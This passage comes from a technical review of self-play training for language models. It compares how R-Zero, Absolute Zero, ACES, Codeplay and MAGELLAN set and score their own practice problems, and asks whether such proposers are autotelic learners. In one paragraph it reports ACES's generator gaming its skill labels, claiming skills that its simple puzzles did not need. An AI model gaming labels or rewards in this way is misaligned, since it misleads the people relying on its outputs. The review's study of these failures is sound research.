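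Even so, training without the filter went worse. The maths average fell only from 48.06 to 47.35, but the average on general reasoning tests fell from 30.41 to 24.26. (The 30.41 matches the system's second-round scores rather than its first-round ones, which average 29.68, so the real drop may be a little smaller.)

The proposer can also get no reward for a useful question, because p is 1 if the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times. Selvendran and Zhang tried to fix this by adding a solver from a different model family, Llama, and giving the proposer extra reward when the solvers' most common answers differed. The resulting solver scored 1.3 points higher than R-Zero's on average across three sets of competition problems, but their method also included an extra round of proposer training, which may account for some of the gain.

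### Why wrong labels can still help

A majority vote only returns an answer the solver already favors, so it is not obvious how training on votes could make the solver more accurate. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), one of whom is R-Zero's lead author, offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They argue that a wrong label has little effect on its own question, because each update combines many questions and changes weights they all share. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

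The effect of labelling errors therefore depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. The part of the update that correct labels share grows in proportion to the number of questions. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 16 questions to 256 multiplies the shared part by 16 and the unrelated errors by 4.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by changing the rewards on a fixed set of answers and measuring the direction of the resulting update. A score of 1 means the update has the same direction as with true labels. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1. Flipping the same share according to answer length cut it to 0.29. Majority voting got 7.5% of the rewards wrong and scored 0.997.

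Training on voted labels was not equivalent to training on true ones, despite an almost perfect score at each step. Over 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24 points with voted labels and 26 with true ones. But the accuracy of the most frequent of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with true ones. Training on voted labels mainly made the model give its most frequent answer more consistently, though it also corrected some of those answers. Of 66 hard test problems on which the most frequent answer was wrong at first, 13 ended with a correct one, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

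These experiments used human-written problems. R-Zero's conditions are less favorable because its filter selects questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and one proposer writes them all, so label errors may be more common and more alike. Wilson and colleagues also found that labels from a frozen earlier version of the model were much less useful than fresh ones, even though they were nearly as accurate. R-Zero fixes its labels before each 15-step solver phase.

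### The argument for a 50% target

Huang and colleagues justify their reward with a result from Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. Take a solver S and a question that it answers correctly with probability p. Let S* be the best version of the solver if it earns 1 for a correct answer but pays a cost for moving away from its current behavior. A number β sets the size of that cost. The KL divergence D, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, then stands for how much the solver has left to learn. The claimed result is

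D(S‖S*) ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²).

The right-hand side is largest at p = 0.5, so a proposer that aims for 50% maximizes the guaranteed minimum of D.

There are two problems with this argument. One is that the inequality does not hold in general. Bae and colleagues also give an exact expression for the divergence:

D = ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β.

With p = 0.5 and β = 1, this comes to 0.120, below the supposed minimum of 0.125. The formula p(1 − p)/(2β²) is an approximation for large β. As β shrinks, the exact divergence peaks at harder questions, with the peak at p = 0.42 when β is 1 and at p = 0.10 when β is 0.1. R-Zero's settings list a coefficient of 0.01 for this kind of penalty. If that number plays the role of β, the peak is at about p = 0.01, and the theory, taken literally, would favor questions the solver almost never gets right.

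The other problem is that Bae and colleagues define p as the chance of a correct answer, while R-Zero measures agreement with the solver's majority vote. With voted labels, S* is the solver that best reproduces the vote, and that solver may not be the best at maths.

Experiments provide stronger support for the middle range than the theory does. Bae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on human-written problems with known answers. Its average on five maths tests was 26.3 without filtering, 27.3 when they removed only problems with a solve rate of 0 or 1, and 30.1 when they kept solve rates between 0.3 and 0.7. Narrowing the range to between 0.4 and 0.6 showed no further benefit, with an average of 29.9. Filters that removed only hard problems or only easy ones did worse than no filter.

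R-Zero's other source for the target is AdaRFT, a method that picks harder problems when the model succeeds more than half the time and easier ones when it succeeds less often. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports the same motivation for AdaRFT, that right-or-wrong rewards give the strongest training signal at a success rate near 50%.

### Results

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on two Qwen3 models and two OctoThinker models, which are further-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The table compares each base model with its solver after three rounds. The maths column averages seven tests. The general column is this report's own average of the scores on three broader tests (MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and BBEH).

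| Base model | Maths before | Maths after | Gain | General before | General after | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 6.5 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 5.5 | 29.6 | 33.4 | 3.8 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 29.3 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 38.5 | 2.1 | 11.7 | 23.0 | 11.3 |

The averages in the paper are slightly inconsistent. In the abstract, Huang and colleagues report a 7.54-point gain in general reasoning for the 4B Qwen model, but that figure comes from an overall average that includes the maths score as a fourth test. For the 8B Qwen model, they report a general gain of 3.81 points in the text, excluding maths, while the overall column in the table implies 4.24. The 4B model's final maths average is 49.07 in the main table and 49.12 in an appendix.

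All four models improved in both areas, but the Qwen models gained at least twice as much in maths as the OctoThinker models. The 4B Qwen model gained 6.5 points in maths, 5.5 of them in the first round. Its general gain came mainly from MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 37% to 52%. OctoThinker-8B's score on the same test rose from 20% to 41%, and questions from an untrained proposer produced the same increase. A rise that large from maths practice suggests the model was partly learning to present its answers properly.

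Selvendran and Zhang used their own scoring method to evaluate a first-round R-Zero solver based on the 4B Qwen model. Its MATH-500 score rose from 43.5% to 59.2%, compared with a rise from 68.2% to 78.6% in the original paper. The solver therefore improves under both scoring methods, though the size of the gain depends on the method.

A model trained with R-Zero and then on problems with known answers scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on those problems. When Huang and colleagues removed the instruction to write maths questions, the results were similar, and the 8B model did slightly better on all three general tests.

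### Self-Questioning Language Models

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system. Its proposer receives only a prompt that names a topic and sets limits, such as "algebra word problems" with up to two variables. One model acts as both proposer and solver, and in the main set-up, training updates the proposer every five steps.

For arithmetic and algebra, the solver answers each question four times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most frequent one. The proposer gets 1 if the answers partly agree, and 0 if all four are the same or all four are different. (The printed formula would also give the proposer 1 for four different answers, because the answer chosen as the label always matches itself, but the description of the experiments rules this out.) This proposer gets the same reward for 50% agreement as for 75%,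 whereas R-Zero's gets more for 50%.

Chen and colleagues considered asking the proposer for the answer as well, but decided against it because the proposer and solver share weights, so there is no reason to trust one over the other.

The arithmetic questions became more complicated during training. An early one was 563 + 247 − 189, and by step 20 the proposer had written 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The correct answer to the second is about 235.69, but the solver's printed answer is 235 because it rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3. If most of the solver's attempts also rounded down, 235 would become the label and training would reinforce the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently.

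Accuracy still rose on tests with known answers. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on 100 linear-equation problems. Rewarding the solver only for using the right answer format raised accuracy to 82.6% and 55.3%, so formatting could explain much of the algebra gain but little of the arithmetic gain. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use each run's best test score from any point in 100 steps.

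For coding, the proposer writes a programming problem and five unit tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. The solver writes a program, and its reward is the fraction of tests the program passes. The proposer earns 1 if the program passes some tests but not all. Chen and colleagues chose this method because checking a program is usually easier than writing one. The coding version of the model improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on 123 problems from the programming site Codeforces.

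The checking is weaker than in Absolute Zero because the proposer supplies the expected outputs and can get them wrong. If one of five tests is wrong, a correct program passes only four. The solver then receives a reward of 0.8, and the proposer receives full reward because of its own mistake.

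## The case that the proposer is a self-directed, interest-driven learner

Absolute Zero and R-Zero check answers in very different ways, but both resemble what developmental researchers call an autotelic learner, one that sets its own goals. There is a reasonably strong case that proposers like theirs are the closest analogue yet to such a learner. Various researchers hold the separate premises, though nobody appears to have argued for the conclusion in print.

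### Codeplay and the claim about learning progress

The group that gave "autotelic" its technical meaning had applied the word to this kind of game before Absolute Zero. *Codeplay* (Teodorescu, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes autotelic learning as a game between two agents, in which a proposer, called the Setter, writes programming puzzles and a solver learns to solve them. The team included Oudeyer, as well as Matthew Bowers, who had worked on Haluptzok and colleagues' earlier experiment in training a model on its own puzzles.

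Autotelic agents struggle to come up with free-form goals, and Codeplay was a response to this. A code language model can write any number of such goals, so Codeplay uses one as its Setter. Reinforcement learning trains the Setter to write puzzles that are both new and suitably difficult for the solver.

The two aims, difficulty and novelty, can conflict. A Setter rewarded only for difficulty could find one hard puzzle and write small variations on it, while one rewarded only for novelty could write new but trivial puzzles. In early experiments, Teodorescu and colleagues found that they could control this trade-off by tuning the reward. They were testing the Setter, so the results are evidence that a trainer can steer a proposer, not that a solver learns more from its puzzles. Of the later systems, R-Zero is closest to Codeplay on novelty because it penalizes repetition, which has a similar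 effect.

The other main premise is Zhao and colleagues' claim that Absolute Zero's proposer maximizes its own learning progress. AZR's reward does not measure progress, but the claim can be read charitably as describing what a proposer ought to maximize, which AZR does only in part. Zhao and colleagues present Absolute Zero as a general method and AZR as a first attempt at it. In the general method, the proposer's reward stands for the improvement expected from training on a problem. AZR uses the solve rate as a substitute because it takes less compute.

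Neither group goes on to rank proposers against other autotelic systems. A slide presentation from the autotelic side, *Open-ended generation of diverse solvable coding problems with autotelic generative models*, discusses children, then curious robots, then Python puzzles, which suggests only that they have something in common. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) cites the robotics work of Baranes and Oudeyer, so at least some people who build self-training language models know where the idea comes from.

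### How the argument runs

The argument starts with the goals themselves. Many autotelic agents choose from a space that engineers laid out, such as the positions where a block could go. A proposer writes in Python or English, so it can combine familiar ideas into a problem that was on nobody's list. Romac (2026), in *Grounding LLMs as Autotelic Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a thesis that Oudeyer co-supervised, points out that language makes the space of goals practically infinite. Even Romac's own method for following learning progress, MAGELLAN, needs a list of goals in advance. AZR does not. (Its designers did fix the three types of problem, so the openness lies in the programs and not in the kinds of question about them.)

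A goal's value also depends on what the learner can currently do. Suppose AZR's proposer writes a program that reverses a word and drops every third letter. If the solver predicts the output correctly in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75. If the same program comes up later in training and the solver gets it right six times, the proposer earns 0.25, and once the solver gets it right every time, the proposer earns nothing. The reward falls because the solver has improved, much as a jigsaw that absorbs a four-year-old bores her at seven. A reward for long or complicated programs would stay the same as the solver improved.

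A proposer therefore has to keep changing what it writes, and there is evidence that proposers do. Chae and colleagues found that AZR's problems got harder over a training run. In *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, one model alternates between introducing bugs and fixing them. The bugs got harder as the model got better at fixing them, though they could also drift away from the bugs found in real software. *Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments*, the project page for SPADE, describes a curriculum that keeps pace with the solver rather than being fixed in advance.

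*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) bases part of the proposer's reward on an estimate of the solver's current limit. After each round, the solver attempts the new problems, and the trainer updates the estimate using those of medium difficulty. As a result, making problems bigger does not by itself increase the reward. This method worked better than a reward based on the solve rate.

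The best reason to call a proposer interest-driven is that the problems it sets change as the solver improves. As long as practice helps, a proposer that stays between what the solver has mastered and what is far out of reach will set problems the solver is currently learning to solve, much as a learner guided by learning progress would. The two would differ on a problem that the solver gets right half the time but never gets better at, which the proposer would keep setting and the learner would drop.

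So far, the argument covers proposers in general. Absolute Zero has a further advantage, because one set of weights both sets the goals and pursues them. Zhao and colleagues write the aim of training as a single quantity to maximize, which in simplified form is

J(θ) = average of (r_propose + λ · r_solve).

Here θ is the model's weights, r_propose and r_solve are the rewards for writing and solving a problem, and λ sets how much solving counts relative to proposing. The same weights produce the problem and the answer, so an update from solving one problem also changes the model that will write the next. This happens even without a reward for proposing, as in the *CompassPlay* experiment that trains a version of AZR only on solving.

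AZR's proposer and solver share weights, which makes it easier to argue that the learner pursues the goals it sets. In R-Zero, one model writes a problem and another works on it, so only the pair could count as autotelic. Romac defines autotelic agents as those that generate the problems they learn to solve. AZR meets that definition as a single model, although Romac's discussion of self-generated exercises does not mention Absolute Zero.

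Finally, no human supplies the problems. This is much of Zhao and colleagues' motivation, since a system that has surpassed people may have little left to learn from human-made tasks.

### Two objections and how a defender could answer them

Learning to write problems from a vast amount of human text may not rule out self-direction in the proposer, since children do not invent their goals from nothing either. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, argue that other people influence most of the goals we care about, and that an agent learning in isolation would not arrive at goals that matter to us. Romac similarly lists caregivers and culture among the things that shape what a person tries to learn. If that is right, pretraining gives a model something like a culture to draw on, and whether the proposer is self-directed depends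 on what picks the next problem.

A similar objection is that engineers supplied the Python interpreter, which determines whether each answer is correct. But a child who stacks blocks doesn't decide whether the tower stands either. Zhao and colleagues treat the interpreter as an environment and compare learning from its feedback to how people learn by interacting with the world. This seems a fair answer for AZR, but it doesn't apply to R-Zero, whose solver checks its answers only against its own most frequent answer and gets no corrective feedback from an environment.

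### Earlier autotelic systems built on language models

Language models already had a part in autotelic agents before Absolute Zero. The agent that Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues built, LMA3, acts in a text-only kitchen, where it has 25 steps at a time to pick up, cut or cook things. OpenAI's ChatGPT does three jobs for it:

- After each episode, it lists up to ten goals that the agent's actions happened to achieve.
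- It judges whether the agent reached a given goal.
- After the first 4,000 episodes, it also invents new goals by chaining together two to four that the agent has already reached. One was to put a yellow apple and a yellow potato in the cupboard, which breaks down into picking up each item and putting each away.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, though this overstates their variety because two phrasings of the same action count as two goals. More convincingly, when the researchers searched the agent's memory afterwards, it held a working sequence of actions for 98% of 69 goals that they had written themselves and not given to the agent. As the judge of success, ChatGPT mistook about 9% of failures for successes and about 9% of successes for failures. The complex goals it invented were nearly all recipes, which Colas and colleagues attribute to the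 narrowness of the kitchen setting.

LMA3 goes further than AZR in one respect, since it can take on any goal that ChatGPT can describe and judge, without an engineer writing a test for it. But ChatGPT, which proposes the goals, learns nothing from the process. The learning happens in a table that stores the shortest successful sequence of actions for each goal. LMA3 also doesn't choose goals according to how well it is doing. Colas and colleagues left that to future work, suggesting that an agent could track its success rate, learning progress or uncertainty and use them as intrinsic motivation. A learnability reward uses the success rate.

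Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, moved from kitchens to code. Their system, ACES, works from a list of 20 programming skills, which give 21,700 possible combinations. Each round goes as follows:

1. ACES picks a combination of skills at random and takes three existing puzzles from nearby combinations, favoring hard ones.
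2. It shows these to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and asks for five new puzzles that need the chosen skills.
3. The same model attempts each new puzzle 50 times. ACES discards a puzzle that the model never solves and gives the rest a difficulty score of 100 × (1 − s), where s is the solve rate.
4. The model labels each surviving puzzle with the skills it needs, and the puzzle joins an archive that supplies later examples.

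ACES started from 155 human-written puzzles, and after 6,400 attempts at writing new ones, its archive covered up to 700 combinations of skills. The puzzles were hard for other models too. The models that Pourcel and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 19% on puzzles from one version of ACES, compared with 60% on an existing set of coding problems. They add that a puzzle should also make sense and be hard for good reasons.

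The skill labels were easier to game than the difficulty scores. In preliminary experiments, the model wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in their descriptions whether or not the puzzles needed them. ACES misclassified these puzzles as rare and used them too often as examples. The researchers reduced the problem by having the model describe each puzzle in a separate step that didn't mention the target skills.

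ACES is autotelic in a different sense from Codeplay. Its goals are kinds of puzzle to *write*, and it uses a solver only to measure their difficulty. An earlier version of the work, *ACES*, also examined whether the puzzles could help train solvers, but the system that writes them does not depend on a solver that learns. In their discussion, Pourcel and colleagues do suggest a self-play loop in which an agent generates varied problems that maximize its current learning progress and then trains on them. Absolute Zero is close to this proposal, except that it uses the solve rate in place of learning progress.

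| System | What counts as a goal | What sets the goal | Does training change the goal-setter? | How the learner's ability affects the goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMA3 | Something to do in a kitchen | ChatGPT | No | ChatGPT sees goals already reached |
| ACES | A kind of puzzle to write | A random draw from 21,700 combinations | No | Solve rate of a fixed model |
| Codeplay | A programming puzzle | The Setter | Yes | Reward for suitable difficulty |
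| Absolute Zero | A problem about a program | The model that solves it | Yes | Reward based on the solve rate |
| R-Zero | A maths question | A second copy of the model | Yes | Reward based on agreement with the majority vote |

### What training the proposer adds

ACES and AZR are unusually well suited to comparison because they score difficulty in almost the same way but differ in how they use the score.

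In ACES, the score helps decide which puzzles appear in the next prompt, and the prompt also includes the score with an instruction to aim for between 90 and 100. The model's weights don't change, so everything ACES has gained is in its archive and would be lost if the archive were emptied. AZR also shows its proposer past problems, but it uses the score to adjust the proposer's weights as well, which makes the proposer more likely to write the sort of problem that earned a high reward. The proposer's tendency to choose certain problems is therefore learned.

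Romac argues that although several systems ask a language model which goals are interesting, most use a frozen model, whose judgment may fall behind as the tasks and the agent's abilities change. In LMA3, for example, the model that suggests goals has broad knowledge but doesn't learn more about the agent over time. A proposer that trains on the solver's results can, at least in principle, keep its judgment current.

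*Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, 2024) describes a system that could also be called the closest analogue yet to an autotelic learner. A language model writes goals as code, guided by estimates of how difficult and learnable they are. A separate agent then trains on those goals, sampling them according to learning progress. In preliminary experiments, the system produced a higher proportion of learnable goals than an adaptation of OMNI-EPIC, which uses a language model to judge which new tasks are interesting.

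That agent is closer than AZR to the developmental theory of interest, because actual progress guides what it practices, but AZR is closer in using one model to write the goals, pursue them and learn from doing both. Calling AZR the closest analogue yet means treating the use of a single model as more important than measuring interest correctly. Someone who starts from Oudeyer's robots could reasonably rank the other agent higher.

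## The case that the proposer is only a difficulty-seeking part

A sceptic can describe the proposer as a part that adjusts its problems until the solver fails at a set rate, much as a thermostat runs a boiler until the room reaches a set temperature. On this description, the proposer has no interest in the subjects of its problems, such as Python or geometry.

### Engineers chose the end

A proposer is trained to write problems that score well on a reward formula somebody else picked, and changing the formula changes the problems. For example, Teodorescu and colleagues shifted Codeplay's Setter between harder and more novel puzzles by tuning its reward. If engineers can change a preference that easily, it seems odd to call that preference the learner's own.

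This objection would also rule out curiosity-driven robots and, presumably, children as autotelic learners. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reviews curiosity-driven and autotelic methods and observes that in these approaches "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress", whether the signal is prediction error, novelty, learnability or learning progress itself. Colas and colleagues describe algorithms that "bake" intrinsic motivations into an agent. Oudeyer's robot did not choose to find learning progress rewarding, and evolution presumably determined what children find rewarding. The robot and the child choose only which goal to pursue next, and a proposer does that too.

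The reply works, but it leaves open whether every built-in drive counts as interest, and in particular whether a drive towards a target solve rate does.

### Setting goals without pursuing them

Colas and colleagues borrow their definition of a goal from psychology: a mental representation of something that an organism "is committed to approach or avoid". A child committed to building a tower, for example, is not better off when it usually falls over. R-Zero's proposer shows little sign of such commitment. It writes questions for a separate model to answer, and gets the most reward when half of that model's answers disagree with the majority vote. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward for a solvable problem increases as the solver fails more often.

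In Absolute Zero, the same weights write the problems and earn reward for solving them, which is a good answer to the claim that the proposer is only a difficulty-seeking part. A learner can also want a problem it will probably fail, just as a climber may pick a route she expects to fall off and still do her best to stay on it. But the climber picks the route because she hopes to climb it one day, whereas the proposer's reward does not depend on whether the solver eventually succeeds.

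This answer applies to R-Zero only if its two models count as one agent. Colas and colleagues treat the boundary of an agent as flexible. They exclude systems whose goals come from outside, but add that engineers can often make such a system autotelic by moving goal generation inside the agent. Using one model in both roles makes the boundary easier to draw, but when Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for a fourth round, that version averaged 43.9 in maths, against 46.5 for the standard version.

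### Paid for one problem at a time

The most damaging objection is that the loop does not measure learning progress. A solve rate comes from eight or ten attempts at one problem at one moment. To estimate learning progress, a trainer has to compare at least two measurements of the same skill taken at different times, and neither Absolute Zero nor R-Zero does this.

Other parts of Absolute Zero do not direct practice toward the skills that are improving fastest either. The trainer draws past programs for the proposer's prompt with equal probability, so programs that exercise a fast-improving skill are no more likely to appear than others. It also gives each of the three problem types an equal share of every batch. If the solver stopped improving at deduction but kept improving at induction, deduction would still take up a third of its practice. R-Zero's proposer sees the same prompt every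 time, and the prompt contains no information about the solver. Anything the proposer has learned about the solver is in its weights, which were trained using solve rates.

Researchers with practical aims have made similar complaints. *CompassPlay* starts from the fact that two equally difficult problems earn the same reward even if one teaches the solver much more. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes a system that learns to use tools on images. The paper objects that R-Zero's reward "captures only how confused the solver is", which leaves out whether a problem calls for a tool or would improve the solver's use of one.

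A defender can answer that current competence is a legitimate source of motivation. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, mention percent correct alongside learning progress as a signal that theorists have proposed to explain how people choose what to explore. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, note that researchers have built autotelic agents that pursue intermediate difficulty, but they think learning progress is more robust, partly because it keeps an agent from "getting stuck on goals where progress plateaus".

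A proposer's reward doesn't have to be based on the solve rate. *CompassPlay* already rewards its proposer for an approximation to learning progress. This is a fair defence of proposers in general, but not of those in Absolute Zero and R-Zero, whose rewards contain no such term.

### A narrow range

Absolute Zero can generate three kinds of question about Python programs. R-Zero in its standard form generates competition maths problems, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on questions whose answers can be judged objectively. They consider it difficult to extend the method to creative writing and dialogue.

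By following learning progress, Oudeyer's robot went from moving its own hand to working a crane that engineers had put in its world. Absolute Zero has no comparable way to move from deduction to a fourth kind of problem, however good the solver becomes.

The range of fields in which proposers work has widened since 2025. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, the proposer receives an image and writes questions about it. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and the solver, which lets the loop run in fields where no program can check an answer. But in both cases people extended the range by supplying a pool of images or a set of preference pairs, and the proposers did not find the new fields themselves.

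How much this matters depends on how demanding the definition of autotelic is. Choosing among goals in a small domain meets the survey's minimum, and LMA3, which its designers call autotelic, works only in a kitchen. A learner that expands the range of goals open to it would be a stronger case, but none of these proposers does this.

### Leaving what is mastered and what is hopeless

Interest also involves giving up some activities. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* reports that people exploring unknown environments without any outside reward tended to stay while their predictions were improving quickly, and became more likely to leave as the improvement slowed. Where they went next depended on how new a place looked and how much progress they could expect there. Ten and colleagues argue that such signals keep people from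 "laboring in vain on unlearnable activities" without discouraging them from hard but learnable ones.

Parts of the two loops do something similar, as the table shows.

| How the solver does on a problem | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | No reward | No reward, and the filter removes the question |
| Never right | No reward | Can earn full reward if half the answers share one mistake |
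| Sometimes right, but not improving | Reward continues | Reward continues while the answers keep disagreeing |

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both handle mastered problems fairly well. Absolute Zero's trainer may reuse a mastered problem to fill out a short batch, but the proposer earns nothing for writing another like it. Absolute Zero also discourages problems that the solver never gets right more reliably than R-Zero does.

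Both differ from an interested learner in the last row. Suppose the solver gets a certain kind of long multiplication right a quarter of the time, and more practice makes no difference. Absolute Zero's expected reward for such a problem is close to its maximum, and would be the same at step 400 as at step 100. The proposer is instructed to write something different from past examples, which discourages copying, but a new multiplication problem can still exercise the same skill that practice isn't improving. Ambiguous and random problems can end up in this row too.

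People don't reliably choose tasks that suit their skill either. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space*, people who were free to choose moved gradually from easier tasks to harder ones. But they also tended to try the hardest tasks on offer, even when these were far beyond their skill, and they repeated tasks much more often than chance would predict. It would therefore be unfair to expect a proposer to abandon every hopeless problem at once. Still, the researchers suggest that people were partly finding out what tasks were available, which a proposer doesn't do by writing more multiplication problems.

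The evidence so far suggests that training on text does not give a language model a human sense of what is worth learning. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared models with people in a simple controlled experiment and found that they chose goals differently. Those models had not been trained as proposers with reinforcement learning, but a proposer also starts out as an ordinary language model, and a learnability reward does nothing to make its choices more human.

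### MAGELLAN: predicting one's own progress

If what the proposer lacks is an estimate of learning progress, the best-developed alternative is MAGELLAN, from Oudeyer's group. It lets a language-model agent predict how likely it is to reach a goal, and use changes in those predictions to work out where it is improving.

An agent can measure its progress directly by taking regular tests on all its goals, but then it spends more time on tests than on practice. To get a reliable reference for their experiments, Gaven and colleagues ran 2,048 test episodes on each of five groups of goals for every 1,000 episodes of training, or about ten tests per practice episode. An agent can instead record results only when it happens to practise a goal. This requires no separate tests, but it misses any improvement that carries over from one goal to another. An agent that learns to grow carrots probably gets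 better at growing tomatoes, but its record for tomatoes stays the same.

MAGELLAN gets round this by having a language model read the goals.

1. **Predict.** One copy of the model acts as the agent. A second copy reads a goal g and a description of the scene, and a small network on top of it outputs C(g), the estimated probability that the agent will succeed.
2. **Correct.** The trainer keeps the results of the latest 5,000 episodes and adjusts the predictor to fit them, giving recent results more weight. Because similar goals have similar internal representations, a result for carrots also changes the prediction for tomatoes.
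3. **Compare.** The trainer saves the last 100 versions of the predictor and compares the newest with the oldest.
4. **Choose.** It then picks goals with probability proportional to their estimated progress. Some choices are random, starting at 100% and falling to 20%.

The estimate in the third step is

ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_old(g)|,

where ALP stands for absolute learning progress. Taking the absolute value means that the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. What the agent ideally needs is its *future* progress, but nobody can measure that in advance, so recent progress stands in for it.

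Suppose the predicted chance of growing a lion has risen from 0.15 to 0.45, which gives an absolute learning progress (ALP) of 0.30. Picking up a bed, which is mastered, has stayed at 0.98, and growing a desk, which is impossible, has stayed at 0.01, so both have an ALP of zero. A goal that has plateaued at 0.5 also has an ALP of zero, although Absolute Zero's formula would give it a reward of 0.5.

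### A zoo in which most goals are impossible

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text game they designed for the purpose. An agent grows a plant by watering its seed, a herbivore by feeding it a grown plant, and a carnivore by feeding it a grown herbivore. Growing a lion from scratch takes at least ten actions, and the game allows 15.

Each goal combines an instruction with a set of objects, which gives about 20 million combinations. Most are impossible, such as growing a desk, or raising a coyote where there is no plant to feed its prey. In the experiments, 80% of goals were impossible and only about 0.1% involved carnivores, so an agent that chose goals at random would rarely practise with carnivores.

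The main experiment used 25,000 goals, 500,000 training episodes and eight runs per method. Among the methods without expert-made groups of goals, which included random choice and keeping separate records for each goal, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category. A version with expert groups learned faster, but its designers had put all the impossible goals in a separate group, so it could easily avoid them.

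The predictor also worked on goals the agent had never practised. Its average error was 0.11, compared with 0.09 with expert groups and 0.53 with goal-by-goal records, where the predicted success for any new goal is zero. The error rose to 0.30 for carnivores because the predictor overestimated how well the agent's skill would transfer to new cases.

In a further test, the researchers replaced all the goals with unfamiliar ones partway through training. When the agent was in the middle of learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN identified similar goals in the new set and continued about as well as the version with expert groups. When the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no signal to guide its choice of goals and had to rely on random exploration. This wastes many episodes in this game, since about 16% of all episodes go to impossible goals even at the final exploration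 rate of 20%.

Separating the two copies also mattered. When the agent and the predictor shared their trained weights, the agent never mastered carnivores, and the predictor classed them as impossible. This result and R-Zero's single-model result suggest that using one set of weights may be a poor test of whether a system is a good self-directed learner, even if it makes the system look more like one agent.

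The results come from one small, deterministic game and a model with 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against extending them to open-ended learning in the real world. In the full set of Little-Zoo goals, 92% were impossible, and random exploration was too slow to find the useful ones within the computing budget. This is one reason the researchers made a smaller set. Longer goals may add another problem, since Carta, Romac and colleagues (2025) argue in *HERAKLES* that the amount of practice autotelic agents need will grow with the complexity of their goals unless they keep that complexity under control.

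MAGELLAN's larger weakness as an analogue is that its agent only chooses among goals that engineers generated from a template, rather than inventing its own.

### Goals written as reward code

The 2024 work led by Guillaume Pourcel (not the Pourcel behind ACES) comes closest to supplying both halves. A language model writes goals as code, and a separate agent follows learning progress. Each goal is a reward function, a short program that scores what the agent does. For a simulated robot, the program might return 1 if the robot is standing on a platform and 0 otherwise.

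A language model that writes the reward function has unusual scope, because the same code sets the goal and defines success. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, engineers fixed how Python checks each type of answer.

In the comparison system, *OMNI-EPIC*, a language model writes whole environments as well as reward functions, such as an obstacle course and a score for getting through it quickly without touching red objects. The system is also designed to produce tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. Pourcel's system produced more learnable goals than an adapted version of *OMNI-EPIC*, but this does not by itself show that the agent ends up more capable.

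### How the candidates compare

| System | Who invents the goals? | Who pursues them? | Who or what judges success? | Does it measure progress? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | The model, within three problem types | The same model | A Python interpreter | No, only the current solve rate |
| R-Zero | The proposer | A separate solver | The solver's majority vote | No, only current agreement |
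| Codeplay | The Setter | A separate solver | The puzzle's own code | No, it rewards difficulty and novelty |
| MAGELLAN | Engineers; the agent selects | The agent | The game's rules | Yes, from changes in predicted success |
| Pourcel (2024) | A language model | A separate agent | Reward code from the language model | Yes, to decide what to practise |

The first three systems don't measure progress and MAGELLAN doesn't invent its goals, so none of the four would count as autotelic if both were required. Pourcel's system does both, but one learner writes the goals and another pursues them, which is also the objection to R-Zero. Absolute Zero uses the same learner for both jobs but doesn't measure progress.

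The two approaches could probably be combined. Gaven and colleagues single out goals that involve code as a promising use for their method. A MAGELLAN-style predictor could read each program that Absolute Zero's proposer writes and estimate the solver's progress on similar problems before the solver makes any attempt. The predictor would have to be accurate on unfamiliar problems near the limit of the solver's ability, but in Little-Zoo MAGELLAN's errors on new goals were largest for the hardest category.

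## Why ambiguous and noisy problems look learnable

A solver may get a problem right half the time because the problem is within its reach, in which case practice should help. It may also do so because the problem has no settled answer, and then its attempts will keep giving different answers however capable it becomes. A learnability reward favors both kinds of problem, because it depends on how many attempts succeed or agree, not on why the others didn't.

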